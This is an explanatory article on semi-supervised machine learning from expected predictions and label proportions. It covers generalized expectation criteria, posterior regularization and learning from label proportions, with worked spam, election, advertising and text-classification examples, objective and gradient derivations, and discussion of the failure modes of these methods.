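# Training models from expected predictions instead of labels

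## What it means to supervise a model through its average predictions

Machine-learning classifiers usually learn from examples that people have already labeled. A smaller family of methods instead learns from averages, such as the share of predictions that should fall into each category. Most of these methods date from the 2000s. They suit problems where nobody can label individual cases but somebody knows a total or a rate.

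A spam filter is a classifier, a function that reads an input, called an instance, and returns a predicted probability for each possible label. Here each instance is an e-mail, and its label is the right answer, "spam" or "legitimate". The filter might return 0.9 for spam and 0.1 for legitimate. Its predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. In ordinary supervised training on 100 e-mails, somebody has labelled all 100, and a program adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. A common choice is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. If the filter gives an e-mail a 0.9 chance of being spam, the loss is 0.11 if the e-mail is spam and 2.30 if it is legitimate.

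Now suppose that nobody has labelled the 100 messages, and we know only that 30 of them are spam. The log loss for a single message can't be computed, because it depends on the missing label. A program can still add up the filter's 100 spam probabilities. If they sum to 42, the expected number of spam messages is 12 too high, and training can push the sum down toward 30. This is close to a real use. *Estimating Labels from Label Proportions* (Quadrianto, Smola and colleagues, 2009) pointed out that estimating the proportion of spam in a user's inbox is often much cheaper than labelling the messages.

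### Expectation constraints

The statement "30 of these 100 messages are spam" is an expectation constraint. It requires the average of some function of the model's predictions, taken over many inputs, to match a target value, b. The function is called the constraint feature and is written φ(x, y), where x is an input and y is a possible label.

A classifier gives probabilities p(y | x) instead of one definite label, so there are two averages to take. For a single input x, the expected value of the feature is

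E[φ(x, y)] = the sum, over all labels y, of p(y | x) · φ(x, y)

and the constraint applies to the mean of these values over n inputs:

(E[φ(x₁, y)] + … + E[φ(xₙ, y)]) / n = b, or ≤ b.

*Generalized Expectation Criteria* (McCallum, Mann and Druck, 2007) averages over unlabelled inputs in this way. For the spam filter, φ is 1 when y is "spam" and 0 otherwise, so the expected value for one message is its predicted spam probability, and b is 0.30. An "at least" requirement can be written in the same form by changing the signs of both φ and b. The target can also be a range or a distribution over several classes.

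The feature may depend on the input as well as the label. In an example from McCallum and colleagues, an expert expects at least 70% of documents containing the word "ice" to be about ice hockey rather than baseball. The average then includes only the documents that contain the word.

The classifier itself does not have to use φ. *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) keeps constraint features strictly separate from the features the model uses to make predictions. Training can therefore steer a simple model toward a property that no part of the model computes.

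An ordinary label is far more specific. The label "spam" on message 17 fixes one prediction, p(spam | x₁₇) = 1, and a hundred labels fix a hundred predictions. One can write a label as an expectation constraint on a single input, and Ganchev and colleagues show that if the constraints leave only one possible labelling of the data, their training objective becomes the usual supervised one. Supervision can therefore range from a single known percentage to a full labelling, depending on how tightly the constraints restrict the predictions.

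A hard rule, by contrast, must hold in every case, not just on average. Ganchev and colleagues illustrate the difference with part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Suppose that every sentence should contain at least one verb. The expectation constraint takes φ to be the number of verbs in a tagging and requires its expected value for each sentence to be at least 1. (Here n is 1, and the average runs over the possible taggings of one sentence.) A model that gives probability one half to a tagging with two verbs and one half to a tagging with none meets this constraint exactly, but still has an even chance of tagging the sentence without a verb. The hard rule would exclude the verbless tagging.

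The hard rule would also take more computation. The tagger is a hidden Markov model, which scores each tag using only the current word and the previous tag. To enforce the rule, it would have to track at every position whether a verb occurs elsewhere in the sentence. The expected number of verbs is easier to handle because it is a sum over the words.

Several of the methods measure the gap between two distributions, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities under p. It is zero only when p and q are identical, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. If the target p is 30% spam and the filter's average prediction q is 50%, the divergence is 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.5) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.5), or about 0.08.

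### Knowing the rate without the cases

Elections are a clear example of labels that stay private. In *Learning about individuals from group statistics* (2012, first appeared in 2005), Kück and de Freitas imagine a "purple" party that won 73% of the vote in district A, 25% in district B and 85% in district C. Census data describe the residents' age, education and income. The aim is to learn how likely a person with given characteristics is to vote purple, although hardly any source records individual votes. A survey could collect some, but surveys are expensive and not always feasible.

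Online advertising now poses the same problem on a very large scale. A person clicks an advertisement on a publisher's website and may later buy something on the advertiser's. Labeling the click as "led to a purchase" requires tracking that person across both sites, which third-party cookies used to make easy. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes how Safari and Firefox have dropped those cookies and offer interfaces that report cross-site data only in aggregate. The publisher sees a list of clicks and the number of purchases that came from them, but the automated auctions that sell advertising space need a prediction for each click.

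Sometimes no record of the label exists. Quadrianto and colleagues describe a company that wants to send discount coupons only to customers who would not buy without one. Sales records don't show whether someone who bought with a coupon would have bought anyway. But if the company offers coupons to one random group of customers and withholds them from another, comparing the groups gives a reliable estimate of the share of coupon buyers who needed the discount, even though the company can't identify any of them individually.

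Experts are another source of rates. In *Simple, Robust, Scalable Semi-supervised Learning via Expectation Regularization* (2007), Mann and McCallum suggest that someone classifying university web pages might guess that about 60% of the personal home pages belong to students. Someone working with newspaper text might guess that half of all capitalized words are names of people, places or organizations. Such knowledge can be quick to collect. McCallum and colleagues found that people who marked informative words instead of labelling whole documents sometimes got an equally accurate classifier in less than a tenth of the labelling time.

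An expert's estimate of 60% is less reliable than an election result because nobody has counted the home pages. Counts can also be wrong, for example when votes are miscounted, so Kück and de Freitas treat the reported share in each group as a noisy measurement and add a parameter for how much to trust it.

### Three traditions

Mann and McCallum introduced generalized expectation criteria (GE) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2007, under the name "expectation regularization". They wanted an alternative to existing methods of semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Researchers had published many such methods, but practitioners seldom used them, which Mann and McCallum attributed largely to complexity and unreliability. Expectation regularization pushes the model's average predictions toward known rates. Its simplest form, label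 regularization, constrains only the overall share of each class.

The technical report that McCallum, Mann and Druck wrote in August of that year extended the idea to any expectation. It also addressed the difficulty of using experts' knowledge in training. Experts often know what good predictions look like, but the main way to build that knowledge into a model was to choose its structure and features, which is often too technical for them to follow easily. With GE, the expert states the expected predictions, and a term added to the training objective scores the model's own expectations against them. By the time *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data* (Mann and McCallum, 2010) gave an overview, other groups had taken up related methods.

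Posterior regularization (PR) also dates from 2007, but it began with a different problem. *Expectation Maximization and Posterior Constraints*, by Graça, Ganchev and Taskar, dealt with models that have hidden variables, which are quantities not directly observed in the data, such as which word of an English sentence corresponds to which word of its Spanish translation. The standard training method, expectation maximization (EM), alternates between estimating the hidden values and refitting the model to those estimates. EM looks for parameters that make the observed sentences probable, which doesn't guarantee that the hidden variables will mean what the model's designers intended. Translation models linked each rare word to four or five unrelated words in the other language, because this made the data more probable.

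Graça and colleagues constrained the model's estimates rather than the model itself, requiring for instance that each word have at most one partner in expectation. Posterior regularization (PR) trains the model toward the distribution over labels that is closest to its current one among those that satisfy the constraints. The posterior is the model's distribution over the hidden values given the data. Ganchev and colleagues set out the full framework in 2010 and showed that PR is closely related to generalized expectation (GE), since both approximate the same intractable Bayesian calculation.

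Learning from label proportions (LLP), the oldest of the three, uses data grouped into bags. For each bag, the learner has the features of every instance and the share of each label, and the goal is a classifier for single instances. Applebaum and colleagues trace LLP to work from 2004 on labelling groups of mass spectra, where individual labels cost too much. Kück and de Freitas came to the problem from multiple-instance learning, in which a bag's label indicates only whether it contains at least one positive instance. A percentage for each bag is much more informative. Interest in LLP has revived strongly in recent years, which Applebaum and colleagues attribute to privacy changes in web advertising.

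### From the average to the single message

The 100 e-mails in the spam example form one bag with a known share of spam. The three filters below all satisfy the bag's constraint perfectly. A message counts as spam when its predicted probability of being spam is above one half.

| What the filter does | Average spam probability | Messages it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 1 to the 30 spam messages and 0 to the rest | 0.30 | 0 |
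| Gives 0.3 to every message | 0.30 | 30 |
| Gives 1 to 30 legitimate messages and 0 to the rest | 0.30 | 60 |

A loss that depends only on the average has the same value for all three. They differ in individual error, the rate of wrong predictions on single instances, but measuring it requires the missing labels. Many other sets of predictions would give the same loss, since there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to pick 30 messages out of 100.

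McCallum and colleagues acknowledged that in most of their experiments the constraints did not determine the model. Many settings of the parameters satisfied them equally well, so they relied on other terms in the training objective to choose among them. Quadrianto and colleagues proved that knowing the share of each label in each group can be enough to recover the correct labels with high probability. The proof requires several groups with different mixes of labels, and it assumes that messages of a given class look alike in every group. The central question for all three traditions is when a model whose average predictions are correct also makes correct individual predictions, and how anyone without the labels could tell when it doesn't.

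## Choosing the constraints and their target values

Writing an expectation constraint requires deciding what to average, which inputs to average over, whether the target is an exact value or a limit, and how far the model may miss it. It also requires a target value, and the quickest values to get are often the least reliable.

### What to average, and over which inputs

A constraint can concern the share of a class, the number of verbs or the topic of documents containing "ice". It can also compare two averages. For example, McCallum and colleagues describe an expert who expects professors' home pages to have more links to students' pages, on average, than students' home pages do.

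Steering a model toward a pattern that it doesn't score directly may not work well. For example, a tagger might score only pairs of neighbouring tags while the constraint concerns runs of three. McCallum and colleagues expected such a constraint to have little effect on a hidden Markov model. They were more hopeful about taggers that can use clues from the whole sentence when scoring each tag, though even then the averages probably won't match the targets exactly. Computation also limits which constraints are practical. Ganchev and colleagues show that training with posterior regularization can reuse the model's ordinary algorithms if the constrained feature is a sum over pieces that the model already scores, as a count of verbs is.

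The same target value can be sensible over one set of inputs and useless over another. A 30% share of spam makes sense over 100 messages. If we apply it to every message separately, each spam probability has to be 0.3, and a filter that marks messages with a probability above 0.5 will mark none. Mann and McCallum raise this objection to an earlier method by Schapire and colleagues, which matched expected distributions example by example. Requiring at least one verb is useful for a single sentence but weak as an average over a thousand, because a tagger could satisfy the average by putting two verbs in each of 500 sentences and none in the rest.

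Narrower groups of inputs usually give a model fewer ways to meet the targets while making wrong predictions. But each group needs its own target, and reliable figures for small groups are harder to find.

### Exact values, limits and slack

If an expert expects at least 70% of the "ice" documents to be about hockey, 85% is acceptable. But a KL penalty with a target of 70% is about 0.07 at 85%, so training will push the average back down. For one-sided knowledge, McCallum and colleagues suggest a hinge score, which is zero on the permitted side of the limit and grows with the distance past it. In posterior regularization, limits are the basic form of constraint. One can write an equality as two limits, "at most 30" and "at least 30", but this doubles the number of variables in the optimization.

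Constraints that are each reasonable can contradict one another. Suppose that 60 of the 100 e-mails contain a link. A count shows that 30 of the 100 are spam, and an expert guesses that at least 60% of the messages with links are spam. The guess implies at least 36 spam messages, more than the 30 in the whole set, so no assignment of probabilities satisfies both constraints.

With generalized expectation criteria, contradictory targets still produce a score, and training reaches a compromise that misses at least one of them. Nobody will notice unless they compare the trained model's averages with the targets. In posterior regularization, contradictory targets leave no distribution that satisfies the constraints, so the objective is undefined. Ganchev and colleagues therefore assume that at least one distribution satisfies them. They warn that this can be hard to ensure when there are many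 constraints, or when an automatic process generates a separate constraint for each input.

The usual remedy is to add slack, which lets the expectations miss their targets. One version requires the combined miss, such as the sum of the individual misses, to be at most ε. In the e-mail example, the two statements are 6 messages apart, so the smallest limit on the sum that keeps the set from being empty is 6. The other version sets no limit and adds σ times the combined miss to the training objective, so it has a solution for any targets.

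Ganchev and colleagues show that for every cap ε, some penalty weight σ leads to the same trained parameters, but this equivalence doesn't identify the σ for a given ε. A cap has a plain meaning, such as "within 9 messages of the target", so one can set it from what is known about the target's error. The penalty is safer when nobody has checked whether the constraints are compatible, but it doesn't guarantee any particular limit on the miss.

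The result also depends on how the objective combines the misses. If it adds them, missing the count by 6 gets the same penalty as missing the guess by 6 or missing each by 3. If it adds their squares, the even split gets the smallest penalty (9 + 9 rather than 36). Both methods treat the two numbers alike, although one is a count and the other a guess. Ganchev and colleagues allow any convex penalty, so one could penalize missing the count more heavily.

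Even when the constraints are compatible, a particular model may be unable to meet them because no setting of its parameters produces the required averages. A model that meets its constraints on the training data may also miss them on new data.

### Where the target values come from

We usually don't know how far off an expert's guess is, so it may help to ask for more than one number. McCallum and colleagues credit Charles Sutton with the idea of scoring the model's average with a probability distribution over the values that average could take. An expert could then say that 60% is most likely and that anything below 45% would be a surprise. McCallum and colleagues suspected that experts would find this easier than choosing a distance function.

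Official statistics describe a whole population, which may differ from the data at hand. If 73% of a district voted purple and the unlabelled data cover 100 of its voters picked at random, the share among those 100 could plausibly be anything from 64% to 82%. A model forced to match 73% exactly would then match the wrong number, even though the election result was correct.

Targets can also come from another task. McCallum and colleagues propose measuring how often a word occurs with each class in a labelled collection and using the result as the target in an unlabelled one. They also suggest using a list of city names to set how strongly those words should indicate a location. Such targets become less accurate as the two settings differ more. For example, "Nancy" is a city in France, but in most English text it is a person's name.

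One can calculate the error of an estimate from a small labelled sample. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen e-mails are spam, the standard error of the estimated share is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 0.046. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 percentage points, in each direction, so the true share could plausibly lie between 21% and 39%. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 400 labels halve it and about 900 reduce it to 3 points. Nine points would be a natural cap on the slack for a target based on 100 labels.

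Estimated targets are less reliable for rare classes. A class that makes up 1% of the data has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 labels. Its estimated target is then zero, and training will discourage the model from ever predicting that class.

The sample also has to be random. In their main classifier experiments, Mann and McCallum gave the model equal numbers of labelled examples from every class. That is a reasonable way to teach a classifier what each class looks like, but such a sample can't be used to estimate how common each class is, so they took the class shares from the full data.

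### Aggregate advertising reports in 2026

Web advertising is the other large source of label totals, but Google, a major supplier, has decided to stop providing them. Its Chrome browser offered Attribution Reporting, which connected advertisements with later purchases without third-party cookies, and a separate Aggregation Service turned the data into summary reports. *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) announced in October 2025 that Google would retire Attribution Reporting and several related tools, citing low adoption. Google marked the Aggregation Service for removal at the same time (Google, 2025). It had already decided to keep Chrome's existing approach to third-party cookies, so advertisers there can still link individual purchases to individual clicks.

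The summary reports, which were the useful part for learning from label proportions, were discontinued first. Lin (2025), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, said the servers would stop computing them by late December 2025. The code in the browser has lasted longer. In June 2026 Lin reported that it was used on 19.7% of page loads and proposed removing it in Chrome 152. Google's *Chrome 152* (2026), the release notes for the version of August 25, lists Private Aggregation, another reporting tool, as removed, but not Attribution Reporting.

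Apple still offers its own system. According to Apple's *AdAttributionKit*, when somebody installs an app after seeing or tapping an ad, the ad network can receive a signed report, called a postback, that contains no data specific to the user or the device. Each postback covers a single installation, not a total, but it can include information about the campaign. A network that knows how many people tapped each campaign's ads could therefore count the winning postbacks for each campaign and treat the campaign as a bag. Apple also has a version for ads that lead to websites, which builds on Safari's earlier Private Click Measurement.

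The gaps in these reports are not random. A postback can include a "conversion value", which encodes what the person did in the app, such as making a purchase. Apple's *Measuring ad performance with AdAttributionKit* explains that the network receives this value only when the advertisement has brought in enough installations to hide any one person among them. Small campaigns therefore lose the most detail, and training only on complete reports would mean training mainly on data from large campaigns.

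Even a complete total can be ambiguous. Twelve purchases from 100 clicks could come from twelve people who bought one thing each or four people who bought three. Applebaum and colleagues distinguish reports that give the number of clicks with no purchase, one purchase, two purchases and so on from reports that give only the sum. They find the sum harder to learn from. They also note that an advertising total may cover an entire campaign, which makes the bag very large.

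Chavez said, however, that Google would keep working with other browser makers on a shared attribution standard through the World Wide Web Consortium.

### Turning labelled words into constraints

For text, you can set targets without asking annotators for percentages. In *Reducing Annotation Effort using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, Druck, Mann and McCallum (2007) asked people to match words to classes, such as "pitcher" to baseball. They doubted that annotators could estimate what share of documents containing "pitcher" were about baseball, but thought annotators could say which class the word indicated. A word matched to a class in this way is called a labelled feature. The method has four steps.

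1. A program proposes candidate words. Choosing the most frequent ones doesn't work well, because words like "the" are common in every class. Druck and colleagues instead used latent Dirichlet allocation, which sorts words into topics according to which documents they occur in, and took the most prominent words from each topic.
2. A person looks at each word and either attaches one or more classes to it or discards it.
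3. The program converts each attachment into a target distribution. The attached classes divide 0.9 of the probability equally among themselves, and the remaining classes divide the other 0.1. With two classes, "pitcher" gets a target of 0.9 baseball and 0.1 hockey. With twenty classes and one attachment, each of the other nineteen gets about 0.005.
4. The program averages the classifier's predictions over the unlabelled documents that contain the word, counting a document twice if the word occurs in it twice. Training then reduces the KL divergence between the target and this average, added up over all the labelled words.

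Many documents contain few labelled words or none. The classifier can still learn to classify them, because training also adjusts the parameters of unlabelled words that often occur alongside labelled ones. Druck and colleagues tested how much this contributed, using word labels derived from the true document labels. On a task of separating messages about medicine from messages about space, the full method reached 97% accuracy. When they stopped it from adjusting the parameters of unlabelled words, accuracy fell to 82%. Counting which class had more labelled words in each message gave 87%.

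The full method did not do better on every task. Counting words matched it at 86% on messages about IBM and Macintosh computers. On a larger task with twenty discussion groups, the full method got 54%, while a simpler method got 57% by using the labelled words to guess each document's label and then training on the guesses.

Druck and colleagues also used a list of 138 words that Schapire and colleagues had compiled for the same twenty groups. With this list and the 0.9 rule, Druck and colleagues' classifier was wrong on 54% of messages, which is still high even with twenty classes. The earlier method was wrong on 64% and needed 400 labelled documents to match the 54% error rate.

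#### The user study

Druck and colleagues then timed three people on three two-class tasks: IBM or Macintosh, medicine or space, and baseball or hockey. For each task, a participant judged 100 words, one at a time, and then labelled 100 documents. The words came first so that any familiarity the participant gained would help with the documents. Document labelling had another advantage, because after each label the program chose the document its current classifier was least certain about, which worked better than choosing at random. Entropy regularization, a standard semi-supervised method, learned from the labelled and unlabelled documents, while GE learned from the labelled words and the unlabelled documents.

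Labelling words was 3.7 times faster than labelling documents on average, and the final classifiers were 1.0 percentage point more accurate. The difference in accuracy was much larger early on. On the IBM and Macintosh task, one minute of labelling words gave 80% accuracy, while ten minutes of labelling documents gave 77%. One participant reached 90% on baseball and hockey after 90 seconds with words, when the document-based classifier was at around 50%, no better than guessing.

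The speed advantage is plausible, since a word is quicker to read than a document, and Druck and colleagues cite earlier work in which documents took up to five times as long. But three people are a very small sample, and Druck and colleagues left out the results of several others who could not finish labelling either the words or the documents because they didn't know enough about the subjects. The figure of 3.7 therefore applies to people who already knew something about the topic. The tasks also favoured the method, because words such as "nhl" and "nasa" nearly identify the topic on their own.

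The participants also made mistakes, with the least accurate attaching the wrong class to 14–25% of the words, depending on the task. Even a correct attachment could produce a poor target, because Druck and colleagues counted it as correct if more than half of the documents containing the word belonged to that class. If the true share was 55%, for example, the attachment would count as correct, but the program would set the target at 90%. Targets measured from the true labels clearly worked better than targets from simple rules, although the rules still led to accurate classifiers.

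### Training with wrong targets

Mann and McCallum tested how much a wrong target harms a model trained with label regularization and some labelled examples. These experiments are from 2010 or earlier and used models that are simple by current standards.

CoNLL03 is a data set of news text in which the classifier has to decide whether each word belongs to the name of a person, a place, an organization or something else. It has nine classes, one of which covers 84% of the words. Mann and McCallum made the target shares less accurate by adding the same number to every class's count, which pulls the shares toward equality. Lowering the largest class's target share from 84% to 80% had almost no effect on the classifier's accuracy, and lowering it to 61% reduced accuracy only a little. Accuracy fell more when they made the nine shares practically equal, at 11% each.

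This test was milder than the 23-point error suggests, because adding a constant to every count never changes the order of the classes. The targets therefore still showed correctly which class was the most common and which was the rarest. The test did not cover other kinds of mistakes, such as an expert confusing two classes or forgetting one.

Mann and McCallum also estimated the shares from random samples of various sizes. On CoNLL03, samples of more than 1,000 words brought no further improvement. In part-of-speech tagging with 44 classes, accuracy kept improving up to the largest sample the data allowed, and seemed likely to improve further with more. The sampling error described above explains why this task needs larger samples. For a tag that makes up 0.5% of all words, a sample of 1,000 words contains about five instances, and the 95% interval for the tag's estimated share runs from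 nearly zero to nearly 1%.

People with a few labelled examples may want to estimate the shares from those examples. Mann and McCallum tried this on two tasks that require a label for every word: finding fields such as rent and size in apartment advertisements, and finding fields such as author and title in citations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task and number of labelled texts | Labelled texts only | With shares estimated from those texts | With accurate shares |
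|---|---|---|---|
| Apartments, 1 | 41.2 | 41.3 | 45.7 |
| Apartments, 10 | 55.9 | 57.5 | 63.0 |
| Apartments, 100 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 77.1 |
| Citations, 1 | 24.9 | 25.5 | 37.3 |
| Citations, 10 | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |
| Citations, 100 | 72.7 | 72.4 | 72.0 |

With one labelled text, accurate shares helped a good deal, but estimated shares hardly helped at all. An apartment advertisement contains 119 words on average, but those words are not independent draws. If the writer describes the garden at length, the estimate will exaggerate the share of words that describe features. The usual formula for sampling error would make such an estimate look far more precise than it is.

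With 100 labelled apartment advertisements, estimated shares did as well as accurate ones, and both beat the labelled texts alone. Mann and McCallum found this surprising, since the estimated shares contain only information already in the labels. They suggested that the model might not reproduce those shares on its own, or that it was learning about new words from the unlabelled texts. But with 100 labelled citations, even the accurate shares brought no improvement, and Mann and McCallum concluded that they did not yet understand when label regularization would work well.

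## Penalizing the gap between predicted and expected averages

On the citation data, even accurate class shares did not help a model that already had 100 labelled texts. The quantity that training with generalized expectation criteria (GE) maximizes, and how it changes the model's weights, help explain how this can happen.

### The objective and its gradient

Mann and McCallum combine three parts:

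O = L − λ · KL(b‖q) − (sum of the squared parameters) / 2σ²

L is the log-likelihood, the sum of log p(y | x) over the labelled examples. It is the negative of the log loss, and it drops out if there are no labels. In the middle term, b is the target distribution and q is the model's average prediction over the unlabelled inputs that the constraint covers. Each further constraint adds another such term. The last term penalizes large parameters, more strongly when σ is smaller.

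The number λ sets how much the gap counts. Mann and McCallum usually made it ten times the number of labelled examples and found that they didn't need to tune it for each data set. L grows with the number of labelled examples and the KL divergence doesn't, so with a fixed λ the gap would count for less as labels were added. For the citations, however, they set λ to the number of unlabelled texts, 1,000, which the rule would give only with 100 labelled examples.

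Most of the classifiers in this work are logistic regression models, which give each word j a weight wⱼ. With two classes, hockey and baseball, the model multiplies each weight by xⱼ, the number of times the word occurs in the document, and adds up the results to get a score s. The probability of hockey is p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Training then follows the gradient, the rate at which the objective rises as each weight rises. Suppose that the constraint concerns documents containing "puck", that b is the target share of hockey among them and that q is the model's current average. With λ = 1, the constraint contributes this much to the gradient for wⱼ:

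(b − q) / (q(1 − q)) × the average of p(1 − p) · xⱼ over the documents containing "puck"

The difference b − q gives the direction of the update. If the model predicts too little hockey, the weights of words in these documents go up. The denominator q(1 − q) comes from the KL divergence and makes the update larger when the average q is close to 0 or 1.

The factor p(1 − p) measures how unsure the model is about one document. It is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.001 when p is 0.001. Correcting a wrong average therefore mostly changes the predictions for documents the model is unsure about. If the model is nearly certain that a hockey message is about baseball, that message hardly influences the correction.

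Finally, xⱼ limits the change to words that occur in documents with "puck". A word that never does gets nothing from this constraint.

With more classes, the formula sums over the classes but works the same way. Wang and Manning (2013) describe the general rule in *Cross-lingual Pseudo-Projected Expectation Regularization for Weakly Supervised Learning*. Each parameter changes according to the gap multiplied by the covariance between the constraint feature and the model's own feature. The covariance measures how much the two features rise and fall together across the possible labels. For the hockey classifier, it equals p(1 − p) · xⱼ.

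Druck and colleagues proved that, for any number of classes, the gradient of the constraint is zero when q equals b. Only the labelled examples and the parameter penalty then change the weights, even if the model still misclassifies many documents. With the 100 labelled citations, the model may already have predicted each field about as often as it should, so it had little to learn from the shares.

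### How a constraint on "puck" changes the weight of "goal"

Mallet, an open-source toolkit for text classification, includes GE training. In the example from Mallet's *Document Classification with Expectation Constraints*, a user writes two lines in a file. One sets the expected labels for documents containing "puck" to 90% hockey and 10% baseball, and the other sets the opposite shares for documents containing "baseball".

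Suppose all weights start at zero and each word counts at most once per document. Every document then has p = 0.5, so q is 0.5 as well. For "puck", the gap factor is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.25 = 1.6, and p(1 − p) is 0.25. The first push on the weight of "puck" is therefore 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.4 toward hockey. If "goal" occurs in half of the documents with "puck", its weight gets a push of 0.2, even though no expected average was given for "goal".

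The word "the" occurs in nearly every document, so the "puck" constraint also pushes it toward hockey by 0.4, but the "baseball" constraint pushes it back by the same amount. The two pushes don't cancel for "goal", because if "goal" occurs in 5% of the documents with "baseball", it loses only 0.02. A single constraint couldn't separate words about hockey from words that are merely common.

In slides for a 2017 workshop, McCallum gives an example of the same effect, in which constraints on "puck" and "hit" also produce weights for "goal", "run", "pitcher" and "NHL". In *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008) repeated their test of freezing the weights of unlabelled words, this time on nine data sets. Freezing them lowered the F1 score on eight of the nine, including a drop from 0.915 to 0.853 on baseball and hockey. (F1 combines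 the share of a classifier's predictions for a class that are correct with the share of that class it finds.) The exception was the data set of financial and healthcare web pages, where the difference was under 0.01.

### Many solutions, and how the parameter penalty chooses

The log-likelihood of logistic regression and the negated parameter penalty are both concave, but the GE term is not. A concave function has no separate peaks, so a program that keeps increasing the value will reach the maximum. Maximizing a concave function is the same problem as minimizing a convex one, and researchers usually say "convex" for both.

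The objective is not concave, as an example with three messages shows. One of the messages is spam, and each contains a word that the others lack. A filter can match the target of one third by giving one of these words a weight of +10 and the other two −10. Any of the three words can get the +10, so there are three such sets of weights. If the objective were concave, the average of the three sets would score at least as well as the worst of them. But the average gives every word a weight of −3.3, and so gives every message a 3% chance of being spam, which is far below the target.

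The initial parameters can therefore affect which solution training reaches. Mann and McCallum started their models with all parameters at zero. In later work on label sequences, they started instead from a simpler classifier they had trained with GE, and got higher accuracy.

Having several peaks is more of a problem because many of them are usually equally good, as McCallum and colleagues acknowledged in 2007. The CoNLL03 data, for example, have 114,264 features, each with at least one weight, but label regularization supplies only nine class shares, of which eight are independent because the shares add up to one.

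The parameter penalty helps to choose between weights that fit the expected averages equally well. If "puck" and "goal" always occur together and a document with both should have a 0.9 chance of being about hockey, the score has to be ln 9, or about 2.2. The model can put the whole 2.2 on "puck", or 1.1 on each word. With σ = 1, the value that Druck and colleagues used, the penalty is 2.4 for the single large weight and 1.2 for the even split. Because the penalty squares each weight, it is larger for one large weight than for several small ones with the same total, so training spreads the weight over words that occur together.

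That choice assumes that words found near a labelled word indicate the same class. This is true of "goal". But if one fan had written most of the messages containing "puck", the fan's name would also gain weight as a sign of hockey, and the classifier would misclassify that fan's messages about baseball. The target value could not correct this. The choice also depends on the units used to measure the features. If a word's count were recorded in tens instead of ones, its weight would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect, and the penalty on that weight would be a hundred times as large.

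For the three messages, the penalty favors an unhelpful solution. The three solutions that pick out one message have equally large weights, so they incur the same penalty. Giving each word a weight of −0.7 incurs a much smaller penalty. The filter then gives every message a one-third chance of being spam, which makes the average exactly right, but it has learned nothing about which message is spam.

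### The flat solution and the temperature

Mann and McCallum found that label regularization occasionally ends this way in practice. In their example, three classes have shares of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, and the model predicts exactly these probabilities for every instance. The average matches the target, so the KL divergence and its gradient are both zero. But because 0.5 is the highest probability, the model assigns every instance to the largest class and is right half the time.

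Training can easily reach this solution because classifiers usually have an intercept for each class, a parameter that applies equally to every input, and adjusting the intercepts is enough to produce any set of flat probabilities. The labelled examples discourage it, since a flat model gives a low likelihood to labels from the smaller classes, but with one or two examples per class this effect may be weak.

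The danger of giving every input the same prediction depends on which inputs the constraint covers. A model that gives every document containing "puck" the same 0.9 chance of being about hockey still puts most of those documents in the right class.

One could avoid the problem by counting how many instances the model assigns to each class and comparing those counts with the target. A count changes in jumps, however, and has no useful gradient. Mann and McCallum instead sharpen the probabilities by dividing all the scores by a temperature T below one. They use T = 0.1 for tasks with more than two classes. (Their 2007 preprint gives 10 for these tasks, although it also explains that values below one sharpen the predictions.)

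Dividing the scores by 0.1 is the same as raising each probability to the tenth power and rescaling the results to add up to one. The flat prediction of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 becomes 0.973, 0.027 and 0.000006. If every instance gets this prediction, the average is far from the target and the KL divergence rises from 0 to about 2.1. The model can lower the divergence by putting different instances in different classes.

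The model can also shrink its weights. A tenth of the weights at T = 0.1 give the same predictions as the full weights at T = 1, so the flat solution still exists and matches the target perfectly. The temperature probably helps because confident predictions need weights only a tenth as large, which reduces the parameter penalty on them to a hundredth of what it was. Small differences between inputs, such as those learned from a few labelled examples, also become large differences in the predictions. For two-class tasks, Mann and McCallum kept T = 1, which leaves the predictions unchanged, and report that this worked well. Even where sharpening succeeds, it affects only how confident the predictions are, so it doesn't rule out the filter that predicts 1 for 30 legitimate messages and 0 for everything else, which is already as sharp as possible.

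Entropy regularization is another way to make predictions more confident. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, and it is zero when one class has all the probability. If training only reduces the entropy of each prediction, it can succeed by putting every instance in the same class. Label regularization penalizes that outcome, so it complements entropy regularization, which penalizes the flat solution. In the 2010 experiments, combining the two helped on two data sets and made no difference on many others.

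### Label sequences

In an apartment advertisement, the best clue to a word's field is often the field of the word before it. A conditional random field (CRF) uses this clue by scoring neighbouring labels together. Ordinary CRF training needs the probability of every pair of labels at every pair of neighbouring positions. The standard forward-backward algorithm computes these probabilities with one pass over the text in each direction, in time proportional to n · s², where n is the number of words and s is the number of labels.

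With a GE term, a program also needs joint probabilities of labels that may be far apart. For example, to work out how a constraint on the label of word 20 should change the parameter that links the labels of words 3 and 4, it needs the joint probability of all three labels. Repeating the forward-backward procedure for each position would be slow. *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning of Conditional Random Fields* (Mann and McCallum, 2008) avoids this by keeping running totals as the program moves through the text. It keeps a separate set of totals for every label, so the work is proportional to n · s³.

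With the 13 fields of the citation data, that is 13 times the computation of ordinary training, and with 44 part-of-speech tags it is 44 times. Mann and McCallum judged this too much for their large word-labelling tasks and used a classifier that treats each word separately. Wang and Manning later used a shortcut from Gregory Druck's 2011 work. It first computes the gaps and combines them into a single number for each label at each position, so one set of running totals is enough and the computation again grows as n · s².

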